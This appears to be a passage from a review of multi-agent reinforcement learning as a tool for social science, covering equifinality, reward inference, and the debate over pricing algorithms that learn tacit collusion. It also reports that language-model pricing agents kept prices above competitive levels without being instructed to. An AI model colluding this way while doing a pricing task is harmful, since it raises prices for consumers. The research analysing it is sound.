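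Gunaratne and Garibay (2020), in *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior*, provide more evidence of this, although they draw a different conclusion. They let a program evolve new rules for choosing a farm plot from ingredients such as soil quality, distance and the presence of neighbours. Twenty separate searches tried to minimise the error in the number of households, and 15 beat the best published result for the original rule. Some of the winning rules have little in common:

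| Rule for choosing a new plot | Error score (lower is better), one per search |
|---|---|
| Nearest plot (the original rule) | 733.6 |
| Farthest plot | 728.3, 752.5 |
| A plot in a different zone | 715.5, 723.6, 730.5, 753.4 |
| Highest yield last year | 714.2 |
| Best soil | 706.3, 728.8 |
| A mixture of six factors | 687.1 |

A rule of moving as far away as possible fits the data about as well as a rule of moving next door. This interpretation of the distance term follows the paper's equations and discussion, although its list of factors describes closer plots as scoring higher. Searches that found the same rule also differ by up to 38 points, more than most of the gaps between rules.

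Gunaratne and Garibay conclude that their results falsify the assumption that households considered only distance. They have some support for this, because the best-soil rule and two mixtures did significantly better than the nearest-plot rule over 100 runs with slightly varied parameters. But if such different rules fit the population curve this closely, we can hardly use it to identify what the households did consider. They acknowledge that they did not test where the simulated households settled. That would be a good next test, since nearest-plot and farthest-plot households should settle in very different places.

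### What changes when the agents learn

In the Anasazi program, a researcher can change the rule for choosing a plot by replacing a line of code. In MARL, agents learn their rules from a reward, so fitting them to people involves working out what people value. Behaviour alone doesn't show this, because many rewards lead to the same behaviour.

Part of the ambiguity is mathematical. A reward of zero for everything makes all policies equally good and is therefore consistent with any behaviour at all. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. So does adding the term

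F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the current situation, s′ is the next one, γ is the discount factor, and Φ is any function that gives each situation a number within fixed limits. Over a long run the discounted terms cancel in pairs:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every policy's total reward changes by the same amount, which depends only on the starting situation, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This remains true if the environment changes, and a modeller who picks the wrong reward from this family will still predict the right behaviour.

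Other ambiguities do matter when conditions change. Suppose a fisher can take a shoal of young fish now for a reward of 10, or leave it and earn 15 next year. A patient fisher with a discount factor of 0.9 values next year's catch at 13.5 and leaves the shoal. An impatient fisher with a discount factor of 0.5 values it at 7.5, but expects the neighbours to disapprove of taking young fish. If that disapproval costs 4, taking the shoal is worth 6, so this fisher leaves it too, and the two fishers' records are identical. If the boats start fishing out of sight of the village, where the neighbours can't see what they catch, the impatient fisher takes the shoal and the patient one still leaves it.

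People also make mistakes, which adds another unknown. Economists and psychologists often model choice between two options with

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

where Δ is how much more the person values the better option and β is how reliably they act on the difference. Someone who leaves the shoal 80% of the time has a βΔ of about 1.39. That could mean a strong preference and careless choices, or a weak preference and careful ones. MARL agents trained to maximise reward usually end up choosing reliably, so their designer may have to invent extra rewards to reproduce what was really carelessness. *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses this by treating limited rationality as something to calibrate, and letting it differ between agents.

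Training time is also hard to match to calendar time. One step of the Anasazi model is one year, so researchers can compare its output directly with the archaeological record. In Harvest, the orchard recovered after 1,500 training episodes, but nobody knows how many years of village life that represents. Modellers can choose a conversion rate that makes the simulation fit the data, but this adds a free parameter.

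Researchers can also make the comparison after the agents have stopped learning. In *JaxMARL-BC*, Montagnani, Coletta and colleagues (2026) simulate households that learn how much to save. To compare the simulated economy with a standard economic model, they train the households, fix their learned behaviour, run a new simulation of 200 periods and average the last 50. This is a clean test of settled behaviour, but it provides no evidence about how quickly households would adjust to a new tax, because the simulated households don't learn during the test.

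Flexible learners can also match a pattern for the wrong reason. The main risk is that the modeller can change the rewards, observations, learning settings and stopping point between training runs until the results fit the data. Sert and colleagues' segregation model, for example, had six reward terms in addition to the learning rate. A neural network's thousands of adjustable weights are less of a problem, because training adjusts them to increase reward, not to fit the data.

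Janssen's comparison suggests running the same environment with agents that move at random, with agents that follow one simple fixed rule, and, where possible, with no agents at all. If these runs fit the data as well as the trained agents do, the trained agents' fit is not evidence that people learned their behaviour the way those agents did.

### Recovering rewards and rules from human data

Inverse reinforcement learning uses recorded behaviour to infer a reward under which that behaviour would be optimal or nearly optimal. Its accuracy is limited by how varied the records are. If everyone in a village fishes in view of the harbour, data from that village can't show whether patience or fear of disapproval explains their behaviour, however many years the data cover. Adding data from a second village, where the boats are out of sight, could distinguish the two. Researchers can then test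 the inferred reward by training agents on it in a third setting and comparing their behaviour with that of the people there. Laboratory games offer more control because the experimenter can change one incentive at a time.

Inverse generative social science searches for rules instead of rewards. Epstein's *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023) sets out the procedure. The researcher specifies the social pattern to explain, the ingredients that an agent's rule may contain, how they may be combined and a measure of fit. An evolutionary algorithm then generates rules, keeps those that reproduce the pattern well, and mutates and recombines them until it meets a stopping condition set by the researcher. Gunaratne and Garibay, for example, used this method to search for farming rules.

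Another study tried to reproduce changes in alcohol consumption in New York State since 1984. It searched for behavioural rules based on the pleasure of drinking, other people's disapproval, how much others seem to drink, and personal autonomy. Of the eight best rules, the one that fitted best contained three nested square roots, which is hard to read as a description of anyone's thinking. The simplest rule, which used only pleasure, fitted worst. Researchers can penalise complicated rules during the search, but they must then decide how much accuracy to give up for a rule that makes psychological sense.

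The method produces a family of rules that all fit the data, so it does not remove equifinality. It still improves on writing one rule by hand, because it reveals the alternatives. If Axtell and colleagues had published the farthest-plot rule beside the nearest-plot rule, few readers would have taken the population curve as evidence for either.

Epstein also warns against confusing performance with explanation. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, beats any human player, but this does not explain how humans play. The warning applies to Osoba and colleagues' case for using reinforcement-learning agents in public-policy models.

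They object that statistical models of past behaviour rely on old patterns continuing and on the data capturing the causes of people's decisions. They also argue that detailed psychological models describe mental steps that often can't be identified from data and are seldom needed for policy analysis. Learning agents avoid both problems, but this doesn't establish that the agents behave like people.

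Their flu experiment instead measured how well learners avoided infection. The learners replaced some of the original agents, chose each year whether to get vaccinated, and earned a reward for every season without flu. After training, a learner avoided infection more often than the original agents, by a couple of percentage points. The reward, as they describe it, includes no penalty for getting vaccinated, so a learner has little reason to skip a vaccination. Real people do so, and the full version of the original model allows for some of the reasons, such as cost and inconvenience. A learner that avoids flu better than the original agents may therefore be a worse model of the people in the survey. To validate it, researchers would have to compare its vaccination choices with the survey respondents' choices.

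### A learning economy calibrated to data

Montagnani and colleagues calibrated their simulated economy to real data in what they call a proof of concept. They use the framework of *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), in which each household receives wages and a return on its capital, decides what fraction of its money to spend, and saves the rest. Its reward is the logarithm of what it spends, so spending an extra euro adds more to a poor household's reward than to a rich one's. A single network controls all the households, but it takes each one's capital, employment and productivity as input, so it can make different decisions for different households.

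The team first checked that a simulation with identical households reproduces a well-known economic model by Krusell and Smith, in which people save under the risk of unemployment. This is verification, because it compares one model with another. For the calibration, they gave households different returns on capital, drawn from a distribution. They trained the economy 110 times, varying the spread of these returns, and found that changing the spread could bring the simulation closer to the data.

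The main advance is speed. Calibrating a model with learning agents is slow because each candidate setting needs its own training run. The 110 runs took two hours, or about 65 seconds each, and would have taken over a month with the earlier software. Trying five values for each of eight parameters, the number Axtell and colleagues fitted, would still take 390,625 runs and most of a year at that speed. Researchers can shorten the search with a surrogate, a fast statistical model trained to predict the simulation's output, which helps them choose which settings to run in full.

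The calibration does not test the reward. Montagnani and colleagues vary how much returns differ between households, but they give every household the same logarithmic reward and discount factor of 0.95. Differences in patience would also make some households richer than others, so a better fit from unequal returns does not establish that unequal returns cause the inequality. Records that follow the same households over time could help separate the two explanations by showing whether households that grow rich earn more on their savings or save a larger share of their income.

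## What did the dispute over colluding pricing algorithms establish?

Few MARL results have been checked as much as the finding that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high together. Other researchers have since simplified the simulated market, varied the learning settings, let the programs' owners choose those settings, put people in similar markets and looked for the effect at real petrol stations.

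Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements between firms. Firms can also keep prices high without an agreement, by watching each other and responding, which economists call tacit collusion. Authorities have been fairly lenient about it, partly because people find it hard to achieve. It might be easier for software, which many sellers already use to set prices. In a 2015 sample of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, more than a third of the sellers had automated their pricing.

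In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let learning programs compete in a simulated market and found that the programs colluded without being instructed to. The researchers concluded that this "should probably ring an alarm bell" for competition policy.

### Two sellers and fifteen prices

In the basic version, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. When a firm raises its price, some of its customers switch to its rival and others buy from neither firm. If each firm charged the most profitable price given the other's, both would charge about 1.47 and each would earn 0.223 per period. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.338 per period on each product. In every period, the two programs simultaneously choose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97.

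The programs are Q-learners, like the agents in Gathering, but each stores its estimates in a table instead of a neural network. The table has a row for each pair of prices that the firms could have charged in the last period and a column for each price that the program could charge now, which makes 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates. After each period, the program updates one estimate by the same rule as in Gathering.

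Suppose the learning rate is 0.15, the discount factor is 0.95, the old estimate is 5.60, the profit is 0.34 and the highest estimate in the new situation is 6.00. The new estimate is 5.60 + 0.15 × (0.34 + 0.95 × 6.00 − 5.60), or about 5.67. The other 3,374 estimates stay the same, so learning is slow.

The programs start by choosing prices at random and gradually rely more on their estimates. The chance of a random price in period t is e^(−βt), where β sets how fast that chance falls. In the experiment that Calvano and colleagues analyse most closely, β is 0.000004, so the programs still choose at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million.

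Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions. A session counted as settled once neither program's preferred price had changed, in any of the 225 situations, for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions settled, but this typically took from 400,000 to several million periods. The researchers then measured the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

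The profit gain is 0% when the firms earn what they would under competition and 100% when they earn as much as a monopolist. Calvano and colleagues tried 100 learning rates with 100 speeds of exploration, and the average gain was between 70% and 90% throughout. In the main experiment it was 85%, or a profit of about 0.32 per period.

### Telling collusion from a mistake

A pricing program may charge high prices because it has failed to learn that a lower price would earn more, so high prices alone don't prove collusion. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak found that Q-learners restricted output, which raises prices, even when they had no memory and ignored future profits. Such programs can't punish a rival for undercutting them, so their high prices probably resulted from a failure to learn. Economists therefore reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding cooperation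 and punishing price cuts.

Calvano and colleagues ran three checks for this. They first removed the conditions that make punishment possible. Without memory, the programs priced almost competitively. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that future losses mattered little, the profit gain fell to 16%. A profit gain of about 12% could arise just because the competitive price lies between two of the 15 available prices.

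Next, they worked out each program's best response to the strategy its rival had settled on. In about half of the sessions in the main experiment, both programs were playing best responses along the path of prices they actually charged. In the rest, the programs came close. The average loss from not playing the best response was 0.2% of profit.

Finally, they forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival cut its price to about 1.54 in response. Both then raised their prices gradually, and in most cases returned to the old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3–4% on average in this example, and price cuts were unprofitable in more than 95% of cases overall. After a small forced cut, both programs charged even less in the next period, which looks more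 like a price war than a system gradually returning to equilibrium.

The researchers also changed the market, usually in one respect at a time:

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Main experiment | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm with a quarter of the other's costs | 71% |
| Small or large random swings in demand | 80% or 70% |
| 100 available prices | 70% |
| A firm that enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |

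The last result is the weakest evidence of collusion because punishments were mild, price cuts were often profitable, and both programs played best responses in fewer than 10% of sessions. Someone looking only at profits would have missed this difference.

Calvano and colleagues called their conclusions tentative, and noted that all the programs were of the same type and that learning was very slow. In the middle of the range of settings, sessions took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years for firms that changed prices every five minutes. They suggested that firms could train their programs in a simulation first, or use faster algorithms.

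### The same market with two prices

A program that chooses among 15 prices has too many strategies to list, and the number of possible pairs of strategies has 530 digits. In their detailed critique, *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) therefore reduced the choice to the competitive price and the monopoly price. Each firm earns 0.338 if both charge the monopoly price and 0.223 if both charge the competitive price. If only one charges the competitive price, it earns 0.368 and the other earns 0.118. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with 16 strategies per firm, so they could examine all 256 pairs.

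Only three pairs of strategies are equilibria at any point in training, and in each pair both firms use the same strategy. In the first, both firms always charge the low price. In the second, grim trigger, they charge the high price only if both did so in the previous round, so a single price cut ends cooperation for good. The third is Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, the strategy from Barfuss and Meylahn's study, in which firms return to the high price after one round of mutual punishment.

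In 1,000 runs, 41% ended with both firms using Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, 2% with grim trigger and 4% with low prices throughout. The remaining 53% or so did not end in an equilibrium. Yet both firms charged the high price about 75% of the time. The first two outcomes, the collusive equilibria, can account for at most 43 of those 75 percentage points, so much of the high pricing occurred without a collusive equilibrium. Den Boer and colleagues conclude that Q-learners do not "systematically" learn to collude, contrary to what Calvano and colleagues had written.

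This is a fair objection to the word, but the two sets of results are closer than they appear in the dispute. Den Boer and colleagues require a strategy to be the best response after every possible pair of prices, including pairs that never occur once the programs have settled. The figure of about half in the 15-price market refers only to prices that occur after settling. Some of the 53% might also meet that looser standard.

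The looser standard is still informative when prices are high. A firm charging well above the competitive price could earn more today by undercutting its rival, so if undercutting isn't worthwhile, the rival's response must reduce the firm's later profits. The sessions in which both programs played best responses had an average profit gain of 85%, so they are good evidence of collusion in the economists' sense. The other half of the sessions provide weaker evidence.

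### Hundreds of thousands of periods against 165

The two-price market also shows why learning takes so long. While both programs explore heavily, punishment is pointless because the rival's next price is mostly random. Grim trigger becomes an equilibrium only once the exploration rate falls below 52%, and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift only below 29%. By then, most programs have learned to charge the low price. To discover cooperation, both have to try the high price in the same period, usually by chance and often more than once. The probability that both do so in a given period is about 2% when Win-Stay, Lose-Shift first becomes stable. In the researchers' main two-price experiment, it has fallen below 0.01% by period 40,000.

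Making exploration fade faster brings that moment forward but leaves too little time for these coincidences:

| Exploration setting β | Period when Win-Stay, Lose-Shift becomes stable | Runs ending in a collusive equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1,230,860 | 55% |
| 0.00001 | 123,086 | 54% |
| 0.0001 | 12,309 | 46% |
| 0.001 | 1,231 | 16% |
| 0.01 | 123 | 1% |

Den Boer and colleagues compare these times with how far ahead the firms look. At a discount factor of 0.95, everything a firm earns after period 165 contributes less than 0.1% of its total discounted profit. Only the last row of the table falls within those 165 periods, and in that row collusion has almost disappeared. In the original experiments, the programs needed at least 400,000 periods to settle, so the measured profit gain came from periods that contribute almost nothing to the firms' total discounted profit.

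The 165-period horizon depends on taking the discount factor literally. If firms set prices hourly, a discount factor of 0.95 means they care about almost nothing beyond the next week. Real firms are more patient. Den Boer and colleagues themselves note that 0.9999 can be reasonable for daily prices, which extends the horizon to about 84,500 periods. At 0.999975, the horizon exceeds 400,000 periods.

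But assuming more patient firms doesn't justify the original result, because greater patience makes Q-learning harder. Each estimate covers all future profit, which is worth 20 times one period's profit at a discount factor of 0.95 and 40,000 times at 0.999975. The estimates may not have time to reach such high values before exploration ends. In the two-price market, the share of runs ending in a collusive equilibrium falls to zero as the discount factor approaches 1. This objection is stronger than the comparison with 165 periods because it also applies to patient firms.

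Firms earn more than the competitive profit during the first 165 periods because the programs are still choosing almost entirely at random and most of the 15 prices lie above the competitive one, not because they are colluding. Random pricing yields an average price of 1.70 and a profit about a quarter higher than under competition. When den Boer and colleagues used prices spread evenly around the competitive price, random pricing yielded 22–26% less profit than competition. The apparently technical choice of price list determined whether the programs seemed to benefit their owners from the start.

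### A punishment that proves too little

Den Boer and colleagues also constructed a pair of strategies that passes the forced price-cut test without being an equilibrium. Both firms charge the high price, except in the period after firm A undercuts firm B, when both charge the low price. If an experimenter forces A to cut its price once, both firms charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high price. On a graph, these prices are indistinguishable from a punishment followed by forgiveness. A loses money overall from the cut at any discount factor above 0.27.

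B has no incentive to keep to this arrangement. If B undercuts A, A continues to charge the high price, so B could charge the low price forever and earn 0.368 per period instead of 0.338. The high price persists only because B has not learned that undercutting is more profitable.

The example shows that collusion can't be inferred from the price pattern alone. The case for collusion in the 15-price market has more support than that, because Calvano and colleagues also checked for best responses, and B would fail that check. Forcing each firm in turn to cut its price would expose the problem too. A convincing test of a pricing program would run both checks in every session and count the sessions that pass, instead of averaging the price paths.

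### High prices from different kinds of learning

The economists Asker, Fershtman and Pakes raised a separate challenge when they found that Q-learners can settle on high prices even when collusion is impossible. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues responded in *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), a short article that distinguishes genuine from spurious collusion. The article doesn't address den Boer and colleagues' objections about time.

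The article traces spurious collusion to how the programs explore. Asker and colleagues had started every estimate of what a price would earn far too high. When a program tries a price and earns less than estimated, it lowers that estimate and moves on to another price, so it explores without any random choices. Calvano and colleagues compared this method with random exploration in a market where the product costs 1 to make and customers pay at most 2. Programs without memory should charge as little above cost as the price list allows. They almost always ended at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, when they explored randomly, but their prices stayed much higher when they started with inflated estimates.

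The same contrast appeared when the programs could remember the last prices but gave almost no weight to future profits. When they gave future profits substantial weight and explored at random, they earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit and punished price cuts. The reply therefore supports the original mechanism for one kind of exploration. It also concedes that high prices alone don't reveal whether that mechanism is at work, and notes the unexplained finding by Epivent and Lambin that the original programs also punish rivals for raising their prices.

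In other theoretical work, *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion*, Xu and Zhao (2024) conclude that collusion results from insufficient learning. They prove that, for a broad class of games, only the competitive outcome is stochastically stable, which roughly means that the system spends its time there in the very long run as random exploration becomes rare. But the theorem describes a limit, and a real program may run for years in a collusive state that would not last forever.

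Both explanations may be right in different markets. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated traders with private information and found two mechanisms that lead to collusive profits. In one, the programs learn strategies in which a price movement triggers retaliation. In the other, they share a learning bias that keeps them all from competing hard. This is another case of equifinality, and it matters for public policy because making it harder for the programs to retaliate might reduce the first kind of collusion but have no effect on the second.

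### Would a firm choose this program?

In the original experiments, both firms use the same algorithm with the same settings and price list, and start it at the same time. Setting the algorithm's starting estimates also requires knowing how profit depends on both firms' prices, although the algorithm supposedly needs no knowledge of the market. Den Boer and colleagues asked whether a firm would want to use this algorithm if its rival were free to choose another.

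They matched it against Exp3, a well-known algorithm that gradually shifts towards prices that have earned more. At a discount factor of 0.9999, they measured how far each firm's total discounted profit rose from the competitive level (0) towards the monopoly level (1):

| | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses Q-learning | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Firm uses Exp3 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

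A firm earns more with Exp3 than with Q-learning whichever program its rival uses, although both firms would earn more if both used Q-learning than if both used Exp3. The choice of software is therefore itself a Prisoner's Dilemma, and learned cooperation between Q-learners doesn't solve it. Exp3's advantage is negligible at a discount factor of 0.95, where neither program has time to learn anything useful.

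Even identical programs may fail to cooperate if they learned with different partners. When Calvano and colleagues rematched trained programs, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. As the programs adapted to each other, it recovered almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) likewise found that collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to a market with unfamiliar rivals. A firm that trained its program in advance would therefore shorten the delay before collusion, but not eliminate it.

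Two more recent studies let the owners choose the learning settings for their own benefit, and they appear to reach opposite conclusions. In Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues' *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025), each owner picks a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor from ten values each. The programs then compete for 40,000 rounds in a market with seven possible prices, where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. The owners care about average profit over all the rounds, including any profit lost to exploration. The researchers simulated all one million combinations of the two owners' settings 40 times each and found a single equilibrium, in which prices were erratic and only slightly above the competitive level. Much higher prices required settings that the owners would not have chosen independently, and Carissimo and colleagues regard choosing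 such settings as explicit collusion by the designers.

In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2026) proves that every equilibrium is collusive when owners choose exploration rates for programs without memory. Each owner can switch exploration off. If the rival's program keeps exploring, the non-exploring program settles on the competitive price and gains whenever the rival's program tries a higher one. If neither program explores, both owners still earn more on average than under competition. An owner can therefore earn more than the competitive profit whatever the rival does, so both owners must earn more than that in any equilibrium.

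These findings are compatible. Conjeaud shows that profits exceed the competitive level, but not necessarily by much, and Carissimo and colleagues also find prices slightly above it. In Conjeaud's simulations, owners choose more exploration than would be best for them jointly, which reduces collusion without eliminating it. The models also differ in what the programs remember and in how owners count profits during learning. Conjeaud uses "collusive" for any profit above the competitive level. Programs without memory can't carry out the punishments that Calvano and colleagues require for collusion, and part of the gain in the proof comes from a rival's random experiments. For a regulator, the size of the price increase matters more than the label, and the evidence so far suggests that the increase is much smaller when owners choose their settings competitively.

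The version of *Artificial Collusion* published in *Management Science* in June 2026 is more measured than the 2022 discussion paper, which called collusion by these programs "literally, a very remote possibility". It accepts that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria, but only on timescales irrelevant to the firms. It also argues that the amount of synchronisation involved suggests competitors would need an explicit cartel agreement. It concludes that whether autonomous collusion is a threat "remains to be seen", and finds no reason yet for authorities to be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms unless firms use them to carry out an agreement or program them to collude.

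Faster algorithms could weaken the objection about time. According to Calvano and colleagues' 2023 article, Frick found that actor-critic algorithms, which learn a pricing rule and an estimate of its value together, reach genuine collusion much faster than Q-learning. Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) continues this work. The other objections would remain, since a faster program could still lose to a competitive one or fail with a new partner.

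### Compared with human sellers

A simulation can show that programs price above the competitive level without showing that they charge more than the people they replace, who may also price above that level. Laboratory experiments have often found tacit collusion between two human sellers, but rarely among three and almost never among four. Profit gains of 64% for three programs and 56% for four look high by comparison. But Calvano and colleagues point out that in some later experiments, groups of three or four people coordinated about as well as the programs.

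Werner tested the comparison more directly in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, training pricing algorithms in a simulation and then running experiments with people in the same market. Some markets had only human sellers, some only algorithms, and some a mixture. In markets with two firms, replacing people with algorithms tended to raise prices or leave them unchanged. In markets with three, algorithms weakened competition when most firms used them and the human sellers were inexperienced. Comparing algorithms with people gives better evidence about the effect of adopting algorithms than comparing them with perfect competition. But these algorithms had finished learning before they met their human rivals, so the experiments leave out the long and costly period in which a firm's algorithm would be learning.

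*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares people and learning algorithms in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the game that the two-price market reduces to. Such comparisons can separate a general tendency to cooperate from the effects of a particular demand curve or price list.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing algorithms became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied how the stations' margins, the difference between the price of fuel and its wholesale cost, changed. They had no record of which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in pricing behaviour, such as how often a station changed its price. Margins rose at adopting stations with local competitors but not at those without. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had apparently adopted the software.

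That pattern makes some innocent explanations less likely. If the software had only helped stations predict demand, stations without competitors should have benefited too. The study is therefore good evidence that algorithmic pricing can weaken competition in a real market.

It doesn't follow that the stations' programs learned to punish price cuts. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 article that field studies of this kind typically can't identify the mechanism behind the high prices. Several others could produce them:

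- A program that ignores competitors may underestimate how many customers it loses when it raises its price.
- Firms may have software that updates prices at different speeds, which Brown and MacKay found can raise prices without any learned punishment.
- A supplier may provide programs to several competitors and choose the settings with their joint profit in mind.
- Programmers may have written a rule that matches or punishes rivals' prices, so that nothing had to be learned.

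Inferring learned collusion from high margins is what Sugden calls abduction, and it fails when several causes have the same effect. The simulation does suggest further data to collect, such as how a station responds when a rival cuts its price for a reason unrelated to their competition, like a software fault. A brief price war followed by a gradual recovery in prices would fit learned punishment better than a misjudgement of demand. Investigators would also need to inspect the station's software to tell whether the response was learned or programmed.

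### Sellers that run on language models

The objection about learning time applies much less to language models, which are trained before they set any prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested pricing agents built on these models in a simulated market similar to the one in the original experiments. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions substantially affected how high prices went, and avoidance of price wars seemed to be part of the reason.

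Using language models makes fast collusion possible, but it replaces one set of doubtful settings with another. A researcher can vary a Q-learner's learning rate over its whole range, but the wording of a prompt has no comparable range. The models were also trained on text about pricing and cartels, so their behaviour is not evidence that collusion emerges by trial and error. However, the experiment closely resembles its target if that target is a market where firms use the same models with similar instructions.

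Real competitors may use different models. Calvano and colleagues raised the same problem for Q-learners, suggesting that coordination might be easier between programs of one type. As of 2026, it is unsettled whether mixed groups of language models collude less, and experiments with copies of a single model can't answer that question. The answer may depend on which models researchers combine, so a useful study would test many pairings and report the results for each, including whether a firm could earn more by switching to a competitive program.

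### What remains of the warning

The dispute did not overturn the claim that learning programs can collude without communicating. Even the critics found collusive equilibria in more than 40% of their two-price runs, and they believe that someone could build an effective colluding algorithm. The claim that the programs keep prices high by punishing price cuts holds in a narrower form. Patient Q-learners that remember past prices and explore at random often learn to punish price cuts, but some high prices in the same experiments have other causes.

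No one has established that independently chosen programs will learn to collude in real markets quickly enough to be useful. Den Boer and colleagues would require a simulation supporting that prediction to have random and initially unknown demand, no synchronised start, and profits measured as firms would measure them. They would also require the program to do well against reasonable competitive alternatives. These conditions are sensible for a claim about independent firms, but too strict for a market in which one supplier provides everybody's software, because that supplier can synchronise the programs and rule out the alternatives.

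The case for changing the law is weaker still, because a rule against learned punishment would do little if high prices came from poor learning or a shared supplier. Calvano and colleagues also proposed a measure that doesn't depend on predicting the cause of high prices. Authorities that suspect collusion could demand a firm's pricing program and rerun it in a simulation of its industry with forced price cuts and different rivals, which they can't do with a human manager's decisions.

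## Do people behave like trained agents in the same environment?

Werner could compare human and algorithmic sellers because both played in the same market. A similar design is central to Hertz and colleagues' case for using MARL in social science. A researcher builds an environment, lets agents learn in it, uses their behaviour to predict what people will do, and then has people act in the same environment. If people behave differently, the researcher can change the agents' rewards, memory or attention and try again.

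Researchers can also test people in a game defined by a payoff table, but then each player only chooses between cooperating and defecting. In a game with space and time, players must also work out where and when to cooperate. Hertz and colleagues point out that the rules of long-lasting fisheries mostly concern where, when and how people fish, and seldom how much they catch.

The researchers acknowledge several limits besides the agents' slow learning from a random start. Purely self-interested agents generally fail to cooperate in social dilemmas where people often succeed, so modellers have to add a social motive. No MARL model explains why people cooperate more when they can talk. The studies also aim for the same pattern of results in agents and people, which is a looser standard than matching the numbers.

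### Reputation and a polluted river

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) ran such a test in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, using Cleanup, the game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. Groups of five play on a map of 23 by 16 squares, with the river some distance from the orchard. Players can also fine each other at a cost to themselves.

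In the identifiable condition, each person's avatar had its own colour, and bars on the screen showed how much everyone had cleaned. In the anonymous condition, all the other avatars were lavender and people saw only their own bar. The agents received matching information. Their input included how much every group member had cleaned in the identifiable condition, but only how much agents within nine squares had cleaned in the anonymous condition.

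The agents' reward was the apples they collected plus a social term:

−α max(c̄ − c, 0) − β max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is how much the agent has cleaned recently and c̄ is the group average. α averaged about 2.71 and β about 0.18, so an agent lost about 15 times as much reward for falling below the group average as for exceeding it by the same amount. McKee and colleagues call this a motive for reputation.

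The researchers trained 120 agents for each condition, divided them into 24 groups and recorded seven episodes per group. They also recruited 120 people, with an average age of 21.5, through a university psychology department. These people formed 24 groups too, and each group played seven episodes in each condition.

| Group average | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | People, anonymous | People, identifiable |
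|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 339 | 604 | 982 | 1,227 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 299 | 422 | 337 | 396 |
| Territoriality | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Turn-taking | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Territoriality is 0 if all members use the same parts of the river and 1 if their areas never overlap. Turn-taking is 0 if one member makes every trip to the river and 1 if each member always lets the other four go before going again.

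Identifiability changed all four measures in the same direction for agents and people, and every difference was statistically significant. But the effects were much smaller in people. Their scores rose by 25%, compared with 78% for agents, and their turn-taking rose by 0.04, compared with 0.19.

People also may not have taken turns much. Five players who went to the river equally often but in random order would score about 0.59 for turn-taking on average. The agents' 0.75 is well above that, but the people's 0.62 is barely above it. The score can also rise because more members help clean, even if they don't take turns. Some human groups did rotate, with scores as high as 0.78. But in a DeepMind article, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) overstate the result when they write that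 agents "converged on the same turn-taking solution as human players".

Part of the difference in effect sizes may come from differences in the game. People react more slowly than agents, so McKee and colleagues gave them episodes twice as long and a river that tolerated more pollution. Apples stopped growing for people once pollution covered 60% of the river, compared with 32% for agents. The team confirmed that the human version was still a social dilemma. Each extra step of cleaning above the group's average went with about one apple fewer for that player, while each extra step in the group's average went with 3.7 more apples per member. Both versions therefore pose the same kind of problem, but that doesn't make their effect sizes comparable.

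### Does the same direction mean the same cause?

The match in direction on all four measures is weaker evidence than it appears, because the measures are related. More cleaning produces more apples, and when more members clean, their areas overlap more and their turns are more mixed. The results on space are still informative, because a territorial solution was possible and agents in Harvest had found one.

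Identifying people changes more than their concern for reputation. It also lets them fine a particular free rider, return a favour, or see from the bars whose turn it is. In a questionnaire, participants rated their concern about what others thought of their cleaning at 4.03 out of 7 when identifiable and 1.82 when anonymous. This makes reputation a credible cause, but the other causes could have operated at the same time.

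McKee and colleagues also estimated that about 47% of the improvement in agents' scores came through turn-taking, compared with 29% for people. These shares are uncertain because nobody assigned groups to take turns, and the groups that did may have differed in other ways.

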